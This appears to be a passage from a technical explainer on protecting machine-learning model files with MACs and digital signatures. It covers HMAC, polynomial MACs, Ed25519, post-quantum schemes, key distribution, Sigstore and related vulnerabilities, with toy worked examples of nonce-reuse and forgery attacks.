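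Putting the key last, as in H(M ‖ K), prevents length extension but makes the MAC depend on collision resistance. If two files of equal length bring the hash function to the same chaining value at the end of a block, they get the same tag whatever the key is. An attacker could find such a pair, one file harmless and the other harmful, without contacting the lab, then get the lab to tag the harmless file and attach that tag to the harmful one. Finding the pair would take seconds with MD5. SHA-3 does not allow length extension, so putting the key first is safe with it, and NIST's KMAC does this with SHA-3's underlying function.

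### HMAC

HMAC makes a MAC out of an ordinary hash function by hashing twice:

HMAC(K, M) = H((K₀ ⊕ opad) ‖ H((K₀ ⊕ ipad) ‖ M)),

where ⊕ is XOR. With SHA-256, the steps are:

1. Add zero bytes to the key until it fills a 64-byte block, K₀. (If the key is longer than 64 bytes, hash it first.)
2. XOR each byte of K₀ with the hexadecimal value 36 (ipad). Put the data after the result and hash everything to get the inner digest.
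3. XOR each byte of K₀ with the hexadecimal value 5C (opad). Put the inner digest after the result and hash again to get the tag.

To extend M, an attacker would have to continue the inner hash from its digest, which never leaves the key holder's computer. The attacker could continue the outer hash from the tag, but this is useless because HMAC's outer hash always takes exactly one key block and one 32-byte digest, so no valid tag is computed from a longer input.

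The second hash adds almost no computation because its input is so short. For the 4.67 GB weight file, HMAC adds three compression-function calls to the roughly 73 million already needed. Software that tags many small items can save some work by storing and reusing the chaining values computed from the two key blocks. Krawczyk, Bellare and Canetti (1997) warn in *HMAC* that the software must protect those values as carefully as the key.

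The nested structure also allows a security proof. Bellare and colleagues showed in 1996 that anyone who can forge HMAC tags can also either find collisions in the hash function when its starting value is secret or forge tags made by the compression function alone. Later collision attacks on MD5 and SHA-1 could be adapted to secret starting values, so the proof no longer supported HMAC with those functions, although nobody had broken HMAC itself.

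Bellare (2006), in *New Proofs for NMAC and HMAC*, restored the support with an argument that does not need collision resistance. It assumes that the compression function is pseudorandom, meaning that nobody without the key can feasibly tell its outputs from random values. In that case, an attacker who sees no outputs of the inner hash cannot choose two inputs that are likely to collide in it. The outer hash then turns different inner digests into tags that look random and unrelated. For an attacker who requests q tags on data of up to m blocks each, the advantage in telling tags from random values is at most

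ε₁ + ½q(q − 1)(2m·ε₂ + 2^(−c)).

Here ε₁ and ε₂ measure how well related attackers can tell the compression function from a random one, and c is the length of the chaining value. For SHA-256 and 2^40 tags, the part that comes from 2^(−c) is about 2^−177. This bound applies to a version with two independent keys. HMAC derives both keys from K, so Bellare needs a further assumption to cover it.

An ordinary birthday search for collisions in MD5 needs about 2^64 computations, which an attacker can spread over any number of machines. A known attack on HMAC with MD5 looks for collisions among about 2^64 tags made under one key, and only the key holder can compute those tags. Krawczyk and colleagues estimated that collecting them over a link of 1 gigabit per second would take 250,000 years. Even so, Sönmez Turan and Brandão approve only SHA-2 and SHA-3 functions for HMAC, with random keys of at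 least 128 bits.

### Polynomial MACs and repeated nonces

GMAC and Poly1305 replace most of the hashing with multiplication, which can be faster on many processors. They cut the data into 16-byte blocks, treat each block as a number, and use the numbers m₁ to mₙ as the coefficients of a polynomial. Leaving out some details of encoding, the tag is

t = m₁rⁿ + m₂rⁿ⁻¹ + … + mₙr + s,

where r is a secret number and s is a mask. The software derives s from the key and a nonce, a value that it must use only once with each key. Poly1305 evaluates the polynomial modulo the prime number 2^130 − 5. GMAC works in a number system with 2^128 elements in which addition is XOR.

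The mask hides the value of the polynomial, so an attacker who sees the tag learns nothing about r. To adapt the tag to a different file, the attacker must guess how the polynomial's value changes. For two different n-block files, at most about n values of r produce any given change, so with GMAC the guess succeeds with probability at most about n/2^128. For the 4.67 GB weight file, which has 292 million blocks, that is about 2^−100.

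If two files share a nonce, they also share a mask, and subtracting one tag from the other removes it. In a toy version that works modulo 101, with r = 7 and the mask s = 20, two one-block files with the values 5 and 9 get the tags 5 × 7 + 20 = 55 and 9 × 7 + 20 = 83. The attacker subtracts and gets 4r = 28, so r = 7 and s = 55 − 35 = 20. The attacker can then compute the tag for a new file with the value 50, which is 50 × 7 + 20 = 370, or 67 modulo 101. With longer files, the attacker has to find the roots of a higher-degree polynomial and test each one, but standard algorithms make this practical.

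In GMAC, r stays the same for every nonce under a key, so one repeated nonce can let an attacker alter any file whose tag they have seen under that key. Poly1305 is usually combined with the cipher ChaCha20, which derives a new r for each nonce, so a repeat exposes only the files that share that nonce.

A training job could repeat nonces by accident if it numbers them with a counter saved in its checkpoints. If the job crashes and restarts from an old checkpoint, it will reuse some numbers for different data. Random 96-bit nonces avoid this problem, since the chance of any repeat among 2^32 files is about 2^−33. HMAC uses no nonce, so it is the safer choice when speed is not critical.

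### Everyone who can check a tag can make one

No improvement in the mathematics can stop the hospital from making tags of its own, because it checks a tag by computing it.

This causes little trouble with one deployer until a dispute like the earlier one over dangerous advice reaches a judge. Sönmez Turan and Brandão likewise note that a MAC's assurance does not transfer to third parties.

Now suppose the lab serves 1,000 deployers and gives them all the same key. A valid tag then shows only that one of 1,001 organisations made it, and a dishonest deployer could send the other 999 a harmful model in the lab's name. Anyone who obtained a leaked copy of the key could do the same. If each deployer has a 0.1% chance per year of leaking the key, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. After a leak, the lab has to replace the key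 everywhere, and nobody can tell from the tags which files are genuine.

If each deployer has a separate key, a clinic that leaks its key endangers only itself. The lab can hash the 140 GB of files only once, then tag the 3,000-byte manifest with each of the 1,000 keys. Tagging takes well under a second in total, and the tags fill 32 KB.

But the lab must still deliver 1,000 secrets safely and store them. It could derive them all from a master key, for example by computing HMAC of each deployer's name, but anyone who stole the master key could then forge tags for every deployer. A person who downloads the model without first arranging a key with the lab cannot check it. A hospital also cannot pass its copy to an auditor with a tag that would convince the auditor. Digital signatures allow public verification, which removes the need for these secrets.

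A key can leak from the side that checks the MAC, as in a recent case involving SageMaker, Amazon's service for training and running models. SageMaker's Python toolkit protected model files with HMAC, so the software that loaded a model needed the key. According to *CVE-2026-1777 Detail* in the US National Vulnerability Database, a routine request for details of a training job returned the key in plain text.

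Amazon Web Services' bulletin *CVE-2026-8596 & CVE-2026-8597* (May 2026) describes a similar leak. The toolkit put a key in the settings of the container that ran the model, and requests for the model's details returned those settings. Anyone who could make such requests and write to the model's storage could forge a tag for a malicious file and run code in the container. One of the loaders did not check tags.

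In September, AWS's *CVE-2026-83551* (2026) reported a third exposure, in the definitions of automated pipelines. AWS fixed it in version 3 of the toolkit by replacing HMAC with digital signatures. The private key now stays on the user's machine, and the pipeline definition contains only a public key.

### Modelstamp

*Modelstamp* (Dhekne, 2026) describes a Python library that combines a digest, an optional HMAC tag and a check of the software environment. It is for models saved with pickle or joblib, two Python storage formats. Loading (deserialising) such a file can run code hidden inside it, so a check after loading is too late.

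When a user saves a model, Modelstamp writes a manifest next to it with the file's size and SHA-256 digest, the versions of Python and of up to nine machine-learning packages, and a list of the packages that matter for the model. If the user supplies a key, Modelstamp arranges the manifest's entries in a fixed order, so that the same content always gives the same bytes, and computes an HMAC-SHA-256 tag over them. The tag protects the model indirectly, because the manifest includes the model's digest.

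When loading a model, the library checks the tag, then the file's size and digest, then the environment, and only then deserialises the model. A wrong tag or digest stops the process. A changed package version produces only a warning by default, because a newer version may work as well.

Dhekne tested eight kinds of tampering. "Pair" in the table means a model file and its manifest.

| Attacker's action | Result |
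|---|---|
| Changes the model file only | Rejected |
| Edits the digest in an untagged manifest | Rejected |
| Replaces a tagged pair with an untagged one | Rejected when the verifier requires a tag |
| Replaces a pair and tags it with an untrusted key | Rejected |
| Replaces both parts of an untagged pair | Accepted |
| Edits the model's description in an untagged manifest | Accepted |
| Replaces a pair and tags it with the shared key | Accepted |
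| Restores an older pair with a valid tag | Accepted |

Dhekne had predicted all eight results, including the four acceptances. The library also behaved as intended in 14 tests of the environment check, reporting changes to relevant packages such as scikit-learn and ignoring a simultaneous change to six unrelated ones. These tests show that the software follows its design, but they do not measure how often it would detect real attacks. Because they come from the same project as the library, they may also miss the same problems it does.

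Checking took 0.032 seconds for a 10 MiB file, 0.326 seconds for 100 MiB and 3.334 seconds for 1 GiB, or 307 to 312 MiB per second. Each time is the median of three runs on one Linux system, with the file already cached in memory. The test manifests had no HMAC tag, but computing one for such a short text would add very little time. At the same rate, hashing the hospital's 141 GB of weights would take a little over seven minutes.

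The environment check would help the hospital less, because it does not cover PyTorch, Transformers or other deep-learning software, or record graphics drivers. Modelstamp also relies on the model having been trustworthy when the user saved it. A pickle file that was malicious from the start would pass every check and then run its code.

### Data that one organisation writes and reads

MACs work best when the same organisation makes and checks the tags, because it has no reason to forge its own tags and doesn't need to prove to anyone else who made them. Much of the data in machine-learning projects is used this way. A lab may tokenise a dataset once and cache the result for later training runs. A training job may save checkpoints to shared storage and reload one after a crash. In both cases, an HMAC tag lets the job detect changes made by anyone who can write to the storage but does not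 have the key.

The key therefore has to stay out of that storage, and out of any settings that other users can read. The tagged data should also include the name of the run and the training step. Otherwise, an attacker could replace a new checkpoint with an old one, or with one from another run that used the same key. The job still needs a reliable record of the last step it saved, because an old checkpoint with its original step number still has a valid tag.

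Krawczyk and colleagues argue that breaking a MAC algorithm does no harm to data authenticated in the past. That is true of a message that the recipient checked on arrival, but a lab might not check an archived checkpoint until years later, when an attacker might be able to forge its tag. The lab would need to tag its archive again with a new algorithm before the old one was broken. An intruder who steals a log's current key could also forge tags for earlier entries, so some MAC schemes protect those entries by changing the key over time.

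Encrypted storage also needs a MAC, because encryption alone does not prevent tampering. Pomona College's slides give the example of AES-CTR, a common encryption mode in which flipping a bit of the encrypted data flips the same bit of the decrypted data. An attacker who knows the layout of a weight file could therefore flip the top exponent bit of a chosen weight without being able to read any of the weights.

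The slides recommend encrypting first and then computing a tag over the encrypted data, with a different key for each task. The software can then reject an altered file before decrypting it. AES-GCM encrypts and computes the tag with a single key. It uses the same polynomial method as GMAC, so it has the same weakness to repeated nonces. It can encrypt at most 64 GiB under one nonce, so a lab has to encrypt 140 GB of weights in several pieces. Each piece's tag should cover its position so that nobody can rearrange the pieces unnoticed.

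## Digital signatures: what a public key adds

A lab that uses MACs to authenticate its releases to 1,000 deployers must deliver and store 1,000 secret keys. With digital signatures, it needs one key pair and signs each release once with the private key. Every deployer, auditor or judge can check that signature with the same public key. For this reason, *DSig* (2024), a paper on signatures in data centres, calls signatures transferable.

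### The forgery game with a public key

Like a MAC, a signature scheme has three algorithms. Key generation produces the key pair, signing computes a signature σ from the private key and the data M, and verification uses the public key, M and σ to accept or reject the signature. *A Digital Signature Scheme Secure Against Adaptive Chosen-Message Attacks* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest, 1988) sets out the kind of attack that the forgery game describes. The game for signatures is the same as for MACs, except that the attacker receives the public key at the start.

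An attacker with the public key has everything a verifier has, so the attacker can be the hospital itself. The attacker can also test guesses at a signature in private, so nobody can count the failed guesses, whereas a verifier can count wrong MAC tags. Checking one Ed25519 signature takes 273,364 processor cycles on a chip from around 2009, according to the designers' web page *Ed25519*. If 32-bit signatures were equally quick to check, one 3 GHz processor core could try all 4.3 billion of them in under five days.

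Goldwasser and colleagues ranked the ways a signature scheme can fail, from most to least severe. In a total break, the attacker computes the private key. In a universal forgery, the attacker finds another way to sign any message. A selective forgery is a signature on one message that the attacker picked in advance, such as a manifest listing a malicious adapter. An existential forgery is a signature on at least one new message, which may be gibberish. The attacker wins the game by achieving any of these, so a scheme that passes resists even existential forgery. Goldwasser and colleagues justify letting the attacker choose messages with the example of a notary, who has to sign more or less whatever people bring in.

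### Signing a digest instead of the file

Most signature algorithms work on numbers of a few hundred or a few thousand bits, so software usually hashes the data and signs the digest, a method called hash-then-sign. The signature is σ = Sign(private key, H(M)). The verifier hashes its own copy of the data and checks σ against the result.

The signature depends on M only through H(M), so it is also valid for any other file with the same digest. As with a MAC that puts the key last, an attacker who has found a harmless file and a harmful file with the same digest can get the lab to sign the harmless one and then attach the signature to the harmful one. This wins the forgery game with a single request, even if the signature scheme itself has no weakness and the attacker knows nothing about the private key. The attack that used MD5 collisions to create a rogue certificate authority worked this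 way. NIST's *Stateless Hash-Based Digital Signature Standard* warns of the same danger for the scheme it defines.

A digest therefore needs twice as many bits as the security level the signer wants. For ML-DSA-87, the strongest version of another NIST scheme, that means at least 512 bits. Suppose the lab uses ML-DSA-87 to sign a manifest that lists SHA-256 digests. The signature protects the manifest at the higher level, but it doesn't make SHA-256 collisions harder to find. A dishonest contributor would still need only about 2^128 trials to produce two weight files with the same entry, though that is far out of reach.

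### Ed25519 step by step

Ed25519 dates from 2011, and web browsers, remote-login software and messaging apps all use it. It works with points (x, y) on the curve −x² + y² = 1 + dx²y², where x and y are whole numbers modulo the prime 2^255 − 19 and d is a fixed constant. A formula adds any two points to give a third, and [n]X means the sum of n copies of the point X. All users share a base point B. There is a prime L, slightly larger than 2^252, for which [L]B is the neutral point, which behaves like zero.

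Computing [n]B from n takes a few hundred additions. Recovering n from [n]B is the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem, and the best publicly known general method for an ordinary computer takes about 2^126 steps. *Edwards-Curve Digital Signature Algorithm (EdDSA)* (Josefsson and Liusvaara, 2017) specifies the scheme as follows.

To generate a key pair:

1. Pick 32 random bytes as the private key, and hash them with SHA-512 to get 64 bytes.
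2. Fix five bits of the first half and read it as a secret number s. Keep the second half as a secret prefix.
3. Compute the public key A = [s]B, which takes up 32 bytes.

To sign data M:

1. Compute r = SHA-512(prefix ‖ M), read as a number, and the point R = [r]B.
2. Compute k = SHA-512(R ‖ A ‖ M), also read as a number.
3. Compute S = (r + k·s) mod L. The signature is R followed by S, 64 bytes in all.

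To verify, the hospital computes k from R, A and its own copy of M, and checks that

[S]B = R + [k]A.

A genuine signature passes because [S]B = [r + k·s]B = [r]B + [k]([s]B) = R + [k]A. Reducing S modulo L doesn't change [S]B, since [L]B is the neutral element.

A forger who could choose k and S freely could satisfy the equation by setting R = [S]B − [k]A. But k is a hash of R, so the forger has to choose R before learning k, and finding an S that fits then means solving a discrete logarithm. In *The Provable Security of Ed25519*, Brendel, Cremers and colleagues turned this kind of reasoning into the first detailed proof for the scheme, which was already in wide use. The proof treats SHA-512 as an ideal random function and assumes that discrete logarithms on the curve are hard.

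Ed25519 also withstands collisions in its hash function, because the signer hashes R in front of M and an attacker preparing two files cannot predict R. The signer has to read the data twice, once to compute r and once to compute k. The variant Ed25519ph hashes the data first and reads it only once, but collisions can then break it. For a 3,000-byte manifest, the second reading takes negligible time. This protection does not extend to the weight files, because the manifest contains only their SHA-256 digests.

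The forgery game does not cover a second signature on data that the lab has already signed. Since [L]B is neutral, replacing S with S + L leaves the equation true, and the new number usually still fits in 32 bytes. Josefsson and Liusvaara require verifiers to reject any S of L or more, but the code published with the original scheme accepted it. A scheme that rules out such alterations is strongly unforgeable. Brendel and colleagues describe the harm at the Bitcoin exchange Mt. Gox. By their account, recipients altered the signatures on payments and claimed that the payments had failed, and the exchange paid again when it could not find the original signatures. A hospital could make a similar mistake by blocking a withdrawn model according to its signature, so it should block the digest instead.

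### RSA, ECDSA and the post-quantum schemes

RSA is the oldest scheme still in common use. The signer picks two large primes p and q, publishes n = pq and an exponent e, and keeps secret an exponent d for which ed leaves remainder 1 when divided by (p − 1)(q − 1). The signature on a number m is σ = m^d mod n, and the verifier checks that σ^e mod n = m. Anyone who can factor n can compute d.

RSA signatures in this plain form are easy to forge. With p = 3, q = 11, e = 3 and d = 7, the modulus n is 33, the signature on 2 is 29 and the signature on 3 is 9. Multiplying the two signatures gives 261, or 30 modulo 33, which is a valid signature on 6. An exercise in Pomona College's slides uses the same method. An attacker can also forge a signature without having seen any from the signer. If the attacker picks σ = 5 and computes 5³ mod 33 = 26, then 5 is a valid signature on 26. Hashing and padding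 the data before signing prevents both attacks, because the attacker would need to find data whose hashed and padded form equals the product or the power. The usual modern padding method is called PSS.

ECDSA relies on elliptic-curve discrete logarithms, as Ed25519 does, but usually on a curve called P-256, which Chrome plans to phase out of certificate authorities' keys, as Hurst (2026), in *Where else does P-256 live?*, reports. The private key is a number w and the public key is Q = [w]G, where G is a fixed point for which [n]G is neutral. To sign a digest z, the signer picks a secret nonce u, takes x from the horizontal coordinate of [u]G, and computes

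v = (z + x·w)/u mod n.

The signature is the pair (x, v). The verifier computes the point [z/v]G + [x/v]Q, which equals [u]G for a genuine signature, and checks that the point's horizontal coordinate gives x.

A large quantum computer could solve factoring and discrete logarithms, so NIST has standardised schemes that rest on other problems. ML-DSA, defined in NIST's *Module-Lattice-Based Digital Signature Standard* (2024), uses lattices. In outline, the public key is a matrix **A** and a vector **t** = **A**s₁ + s₂, where s₁ and s₂ are secret vectors with small entries. Adding s₂ makes it infeasible to find s₁ by any known method, whereas ordinary algebra would recover s₁ from **A**s₁ alone. Signing resembles Ed25519. The signer picks a random vector y, hashes a commitment to it together with the message to get a challenge c, and answers with y + c·s₁.

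Those answers would be slightly biased towards the secret, and enough of them would reveal it. The signer therefore discards any answer with entries outside a safe range and starts again. Signing with ML-DSA-65 takes about five attempts on average.

SLH-DSA relies only on hash functions. One key pair stands for at least 2^63 smaller key pairs, all derived from a single seed. Each smaller pair can safely sign a few messages. Signatures are long because each contains a small key's signature on the message, plus a chain of further signatures and Merkle-tree proofs that link the small key to the public key. The main key pair can sign up to 2^64 messages, which would take more than 58 years at 10 billion a second. In 2026, NIST proposed further versions with a lower limit, which users must make sure never to exceed. A lab that signs a few releases a month could easily keep count.

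| Scheme | Hard problem | Public key (bytes) | Signature (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-2048 | Factoring | 256, plus the exponent | 256 |
| ECDSA with P-256 | Elliptic-curve discrete logarithm | 64, or 33 compressed | 64 |
| Ed25519 | Elliptic-curve discrete logarithm | 32 | 64 |
| ML-DSA-44 | Lattice problems | 1,312 | 2,420 |
| ML-DSA-65 | Lattice problems | 1,952 | 3,309 |
| ML-DSA-87 | Lattice problems | 2,592 | 4,627 |
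| SLH-DSA, smallest signature | Attacking a hash function | 32 | 7,856 |
| SLH-DSA, largest signature | Attacking a hash function | 64 | 49,856 |

Signature size matters in a web connection, which may carry several signatures, but hardly matters for a model. Even the longest signature in the table adds less than 50 kB to the hospital's 140 GB of weights.

An eavesdropper can record encrypted data today and decrypt it when a quantum computer exists. The IETF's *ML-DSA Security Considerations* (2026) explains that a signature forger must wait for the quantum computer, and gains something only if verifiers still trust the old public key by then. A public key built into a hospital device with a 15-year life is therefore more exposed than one the lab replaces every year.

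### Repeated and predictable nonces

The security of ECDSA depends on a fresh, secret nonce for every signature. Suppose the lab's software uses the same nonce u for two manifests. The value x depends only on u, so it is the same in both signatures, and anyone who compares them will notice. Subtracting one equation from the other removes the private key:

u = (z₂ − z₁)/(v₂ − v₁) mod n.

In a toy version modulo 101, let the private key be w = 13, the nonce u = 7 and x = 30. The digests z₁ = 5 and z₂ = 9 then give v₁ = 42 and v₂ = 57. The digests differ by 4 and the v values by 15, so the attacker solves 15u = 4 and gets u = 7, since 15 × 7 = 105, which is 4 modulo 101. Then x·w = v₁·u − z₁ = 294 − 5 = 289, or 87 modulo 101, and solving 30w = 87 gives w = 13. With real 256-bit numbers the calculation takes a fraction of a second. A repeated nonce in GMAC lets an attacker forge tags under one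 shared key, whereas here it reveals the private key whose signatures every deployer trusts.

Sony made this mistake with the PlayStation 3. In December 2010 a group called fail0verflow announced that the company had signed software with an unchanging nonce, which let the group compute a private key.

A nonce that the attacker can guess is just as bad, since one signature and its nonce are enough to solve for w. Even a small bias in the nonces can expose the private key. In 2024, researchers at Ruhr University Bochum found that PuTTY, a remote-login program, always set the first 9 bits of its nonces to zero when signing with the 521-bit curve P-521, so an attacker could recover the private key from about 60 signatures. Developers also used PuTTY's keys to sign changes to code, and often publish those signatures.

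Ed25519 needs no random number at signing time because it computes r from the secret prefix and the data. Different data gives a different r, and signing the same data again produces the same signature. This helps if, for example, someone copies a virtual machine along with the state of its random-number generator, and both copies then sign releases.

Signing can still expose s. Some libraries have let the calling program supply the public key A when signing. The value r does not depend on A but k does, so an attacker who can get the same data signed with two different values of A can compute s from S₁ − S₂ = (k₁ − k₂)s. A hardware fault that disturbs the calculation of k can have the same effect. In NIST's default for ML-DSA, which combines both methods, the signer derives y from a stored secret, the message and fresh randomness, so a poor random-number generator alone does not expose the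 key.

### Keys that a dishonest signer makes

In the forgery game, the signer runs key generation as specified, but a dishonest publisher may not. Suppose the publisher announces the neutral point as its Ed25519 public key A. Then [k]A is neutral for every k, and the verification equation reduces to [S]B = R. The publisher can pick any S and set R = [S]B, and the resulting signature passes verification for every file. The publisher could then send an auditor and a hospital different models with the same valid signature. Anyone else could also sign under that key, since doing so requires no secret.

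A verifier can prevent this by rejecting the neutral point and a few related ones, as the cryptographic library libsodium does. Brendel and colleagues prove that, with this check, an Ed25519 signature identifies a single message, even if the signer chose the key maliciously. The check is easy to forget. A flaw in Sigstore, a system for signing software, also involved a degenerate key.

SLH-DSA does not guarantee this property either. A key's owner can look for two messages that share a signature by searching for a collision in one of the scheme's internal hashes. This takes about 2^115.5 hash computations for the version with the smallest signatures, according to NIST's formula. That is infeasible today, but it is less than the scheme's security level against forgery.

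In a key-substitution attack, an attacker takes the lab's signature on a model and constructs a new public key that also verifies the signature. The attacker can then claim to have signed the model without having forged a signature. Brendel and colleagues prove that Ed25519 resists this attack. ML-DSA hashes the public key along with the message, partly to get the same protection.

### Whether the lab can deny its signature

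In the dispute over dangerous advice, a MAC tag would prove nothing to a judge, but the hospital can now show the manifest, the signature and the lab's public key. A valid signature proves only that someone used the lab's private key on this manifest. NIST's wording, that the signer "cannot easily repudiate" the signature, is therefore more accurate than the claim in *DSig* that the signer "cannot deny" having signed. To conclude that the lab knowingly released the model, the judge needs several further premises, and the lab can contest each of them.

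The hospital must show that only the lab ever held the private key. A cloud provider might have generated it, or a dozen engineers might have copies. The key might also have been guessable from the start. Between 2006 and 2008, a faulty change to the OpenSSL library in the Debian operating system left only about 33,000 possible keys of each type and size, few enough for an attacker to list them all. The usual remedy is to generate the key inside a hardware security module, a device designed never to reveal it, and to keep a record of who may use the device. Showing the judge which employee signed requires a separate key for each employee. The hospital must also show that the public key is the lab's, typically with a certificate.

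The lab might admit that the key was its own but say that a thief used it. A thief's signature is no different from the lab's, so the signature cannot show who used the key. A signer who wants to escape responsibility could even leak the key on purpose and then claim that anyone might have signed. Keeping the key in a hardware module makes it difficult to copy, although an intruder in the lab's network may still be able to send the module files to sign. A contract can cover the remaining risk by making the lab answerable for every signature until it reports a theft and revokes the key.

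That remedy makes the time of signing important. If the lab reported the theft on 10 March, the judge has to know whether the signature was made before then. A date inside the manifest doesn't prove this, because the thief could have written 1 February. The lab or the hospital can send a digest of the signature to a timestamping service, which adds the time and signs both. If the judge trusts the service, the timestamp shows that the signature existed by then. It doesn't help with signatures that a thief made before the lab noticed the theft. A timestamp can also keep an old signature useful as evidence after a quantum computer has broken the signature scheme, if the service used a scheme that the computer cannot break.

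Finally, the lab might say that it never meant to sign this model. An engineer may approve "version 2, corrected drug doses" on a screen while the hardware module receives only a digest, computed by a build server that an intruder controls. Many pipelines sign automatically with nobody watching. The lab can reduce this risk by having a second machine compute the digest from the tested files and requiring two people to compare the digests before the module signs. The manifest can also name the version and include the digest of the test report, so that the lab cannot easily claim that it confused two releases. These checks do not require anyone to understand the weights, and the lab would still sign a model with a backdoor that its tests had missed.

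## Linking a signing key to a publisher

A judge deciding whether the lab released a model needs proof that the public key is the lab's, and the hospital needs the same proof when it downloads the files. Anyone can generate a key pair in a fraction of a second, put the lab's name next to the public key, and sign a harmful model with the private key, and the signature will pass the check. A valid signature shows that whoever holds the private key signed the files, which is of little use to the hospital if it doesn't know who holds the key.

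Nesbitt notes in *Signing is for the bad days* (2026) that a signature can show that the file was the right one to begin with, which a stored digest cannot. This requires the hospital to link the key to the lab. It can get the key from the lab in advance, rely on a certificate authority to vouch for it, or use a service that ties a short-lived certificate to an online login.

### A key distributed in advance

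The hospital can pin the lab's public key the same way it pins a digest, but it can use one key to check every later release. An Ed25519 public key is short enough for the lab to print in a contract.

Minisign, a tool for signing files, works this way. Denis designed its public keys to be short enough to copy and paste (*Minisign 2 is here*, 2026). The signer can also attach a signed comment, such as a version number, so that a verifier can recognise an old release even though its signature is valid. As with a version number under a MAC, the hospital still has to know which version to expect.

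This method becomes laborious with many publishers. A hospital that uses models from 40 labs must get 40 keys, each through a safe channel. If a lab replaces its key, it must safely deliver the new one to every verifier. It could sign the new key with the old one, but anyone who stole the old key could do the same. People who have never dealt with the lab will probably copy its key from the page that offers the model, and an attacker who controls the hub can edit that page.

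### Certificate chains

A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a named person, organisation or website. A certificate authority checks the lab's identity and signs a certificate containing the lab's name, its public key and an expiry date. Most authorities keep their main key, the root, offline and use it only to certify intermediate keys, which sign customers' certificates.

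The hospital stores the root certificate as its trust anchor. Its software then checks the root's signature on the intermediate certificate, the intermediate's signature on the lab's certificate, and the lab's signature on the model. The software must also compare the name in the signer's certificate with the lab's name. Without that comparison, the chain shows only that some customer of the authority signed the model.

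One root can cover thousands of publishers, including some that the hospital has never heard of. The drawback is that the hospital depends on every authority it trusts, not just the one that the lab chose. *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds* (Helme, 2026) describes a researcher's report from October 2026 that anyone could work out the private keys of eight intermediate certificates belonging to the authority eMudhra. Each key should have been a random 384-bit number, but all eight were below 256, and one was 4.

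The public key is the fixed point G multiplied by the private key, so an attacker could compute [1]G, [2]G, [3]G and so on, and find a match in at most 255 steps. Helme recovered all eight keys on a laptop in less than a second. The format of the certificates looked normal because [4]G is a valid point.

Six of the keys were for websites and two (66 and 237) were for signing code. An attacker could have used those two to issue a code-signing certificate in the name of a lab that had never dealt with eMudhra, and a verifier that trusted the root above them would have accepted it. The certificates dated from April 2025, and there is no way to tell whether anyone exploited them before the report.

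### Signing a model with Sigstore

Sigstore is an open-source signing system in which publishers don't keep long-term keys. Its certificate authority, Fulcio, issues certificates that last about ten minutes and ties each one to an online login. Rekor, its transparency log, is a public append-only record of signing events that outsiders can audit. To sign the 70-billion-parameter model, the lab's software would go through these steps:

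1. **Hashing.** The software hashes the files and lists the digests in a manifest. At the speed Dhekne measured for Modelstamp, this takes more than seven minutes, so it should finish before the certificate's ten minutes begin.
2. **Login.** It asks a login provider, such as GitHub or Google, for a token, which is a short signed statement of who is logged in. The identity can be an engineer's email address or an automated workflow. The protocol for this is OpenID Connect (OIDC).
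3. **One-time key.** It generates a new key pair and keeps the private key in memory.
4. **Certificate.** It sends Fulcio the token and the public key, with a signature to prove that it holds the private key. Fulcio checks both and issues a certificate containing the public key, the identity and the provider.
5. **Signature.** It signs the manifest and deletes the private key.
6. **Evidence of the time.** It sends the signature, the certificate and the manifest's digest to Rekor, which adds an entry and returns an inclusion proof. It can also get a timestamp from a separate service.

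The lab publishes the signature, the certificate and the evidence of the time in a small file next to the model. The certificate will have expired when the hospital checks the model months later, but the hospital can still rely on the signature if the evidence shows that it existed during the ten minutes when the certificate was valid. Somebody who steals the one-time key an hour after signing normally can't use it to make a signature that passes this check, because the new signature would get a time after the certificate expired.

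The hospital still needs a trust anchor, namely the public keys of Fulcio, Rekor and any timestamping service. Sigstore distributes these keys under a root of trust that five keyholders signed in 2021, according to Nesbitt. The same anchor works for every publisher who uses Sigstore.

| | Key distributed in advance | Certificate chain | Short-lived certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the hospital needs beforehand | The lab's public key | A root certificate and the lab's name | Sigstore's public keys, the lab's login identity and its login provider |
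| Who could impersonate the lab | Anyone with the lab's private key | Anyone with the lab's private key, or any authority the hospital trusts | Anyone who controls the lab's login, the login provider or Fulcio |
| Response to a theft | Send every verifier a new key | Revoke the certificate | Recover the login and tell verifiers which releases to reject |

Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends this method as the default for every machine-learning pipeline. That default is reasonable for a lab with thousands of users it has never met. A hospital that has a contract with a single lab may be better off exchanging a key with it in advance, because fewer outsiders could then impersonate the lab.

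### What the verifier must check

To accept a model signed with Sigstore, the hospital's software has to establish all of the following:

- The certificate comes from Fulcio.
- It contains the identity and the login provider that the hospital expects.
- The signature on the manifest is valid under the certificate's public key.
- Any log entry carries the log's own signature and refers to this manifest, this signature and this key.
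- A trustworthy source places the signature within the certificate's ten minutes.
- The files on disk match the manifest.

The expected identity is the easiest item to neglect. Anyone with an email account can get a genuine certificate from Fulcio, so a model "signed with Sigstore" could have come from anybody. The hospital therefore has to learn the lab's identity in advance, as it would a public key. It also has to check the login provider, because another provider might issue a token for the same email address. An identity is easier to handle than a key because people can read it and it stays the same between releases, but people can also mistake one name for another. The employees who joined an impostor's Hugging Face account made this mistake, and a signature from that account would have been valid for the impostor's identity.

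In 2026, Cosign, a Sigstore tool for signing and verifying files, turned out to omit one of these checks. Debian's *CVE-2026-22703* describes how Cosign could accept a log entry unrelated to the file. Somebody with a stolen key could attach such an entry, and the key's owner would find no trace of the forgery. The developers fixed this in versions 2.6.2 and 3.0.4.

Two other flaws involved expiry dates. Cosign accepted certificates from an issuing authority whose own certificate had expired, though Debian's *CVE-2026-24122* notes that this did not affect users of the public Sigstore service. Until version 1.2.1, the sigstore-go library did not check whether a signature was made within a long-lived key's validity period, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-54787* (2026).

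The certificate authority can also check a token against the wrong keys. Fulcio fetches the login provider's public keys over the internet to verify tokens. Cybersecurity Help's *Insufficient verification of data authenticity in Fulcio* describes how an attacker could redirect that request to another server and get Fulcio to store the attacker's keys instead. Fulcio might then accept tokens made by the attacker. The hospital could not detect this by checking the resulting certificate, because Fulcio itself issued it.

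### OpenSSF Model Signing

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has adapted these methods to models. In April 2025, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues announced the first stable version of a signing tool in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, after about a year of work. The project's leaders came from Google, NVIDIA and the AI security company HiddenLayer. In June, the group published the tool's signature format as a specification, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). An OMS signature is a separate file that holds a signed manifest and the material needed to check it.

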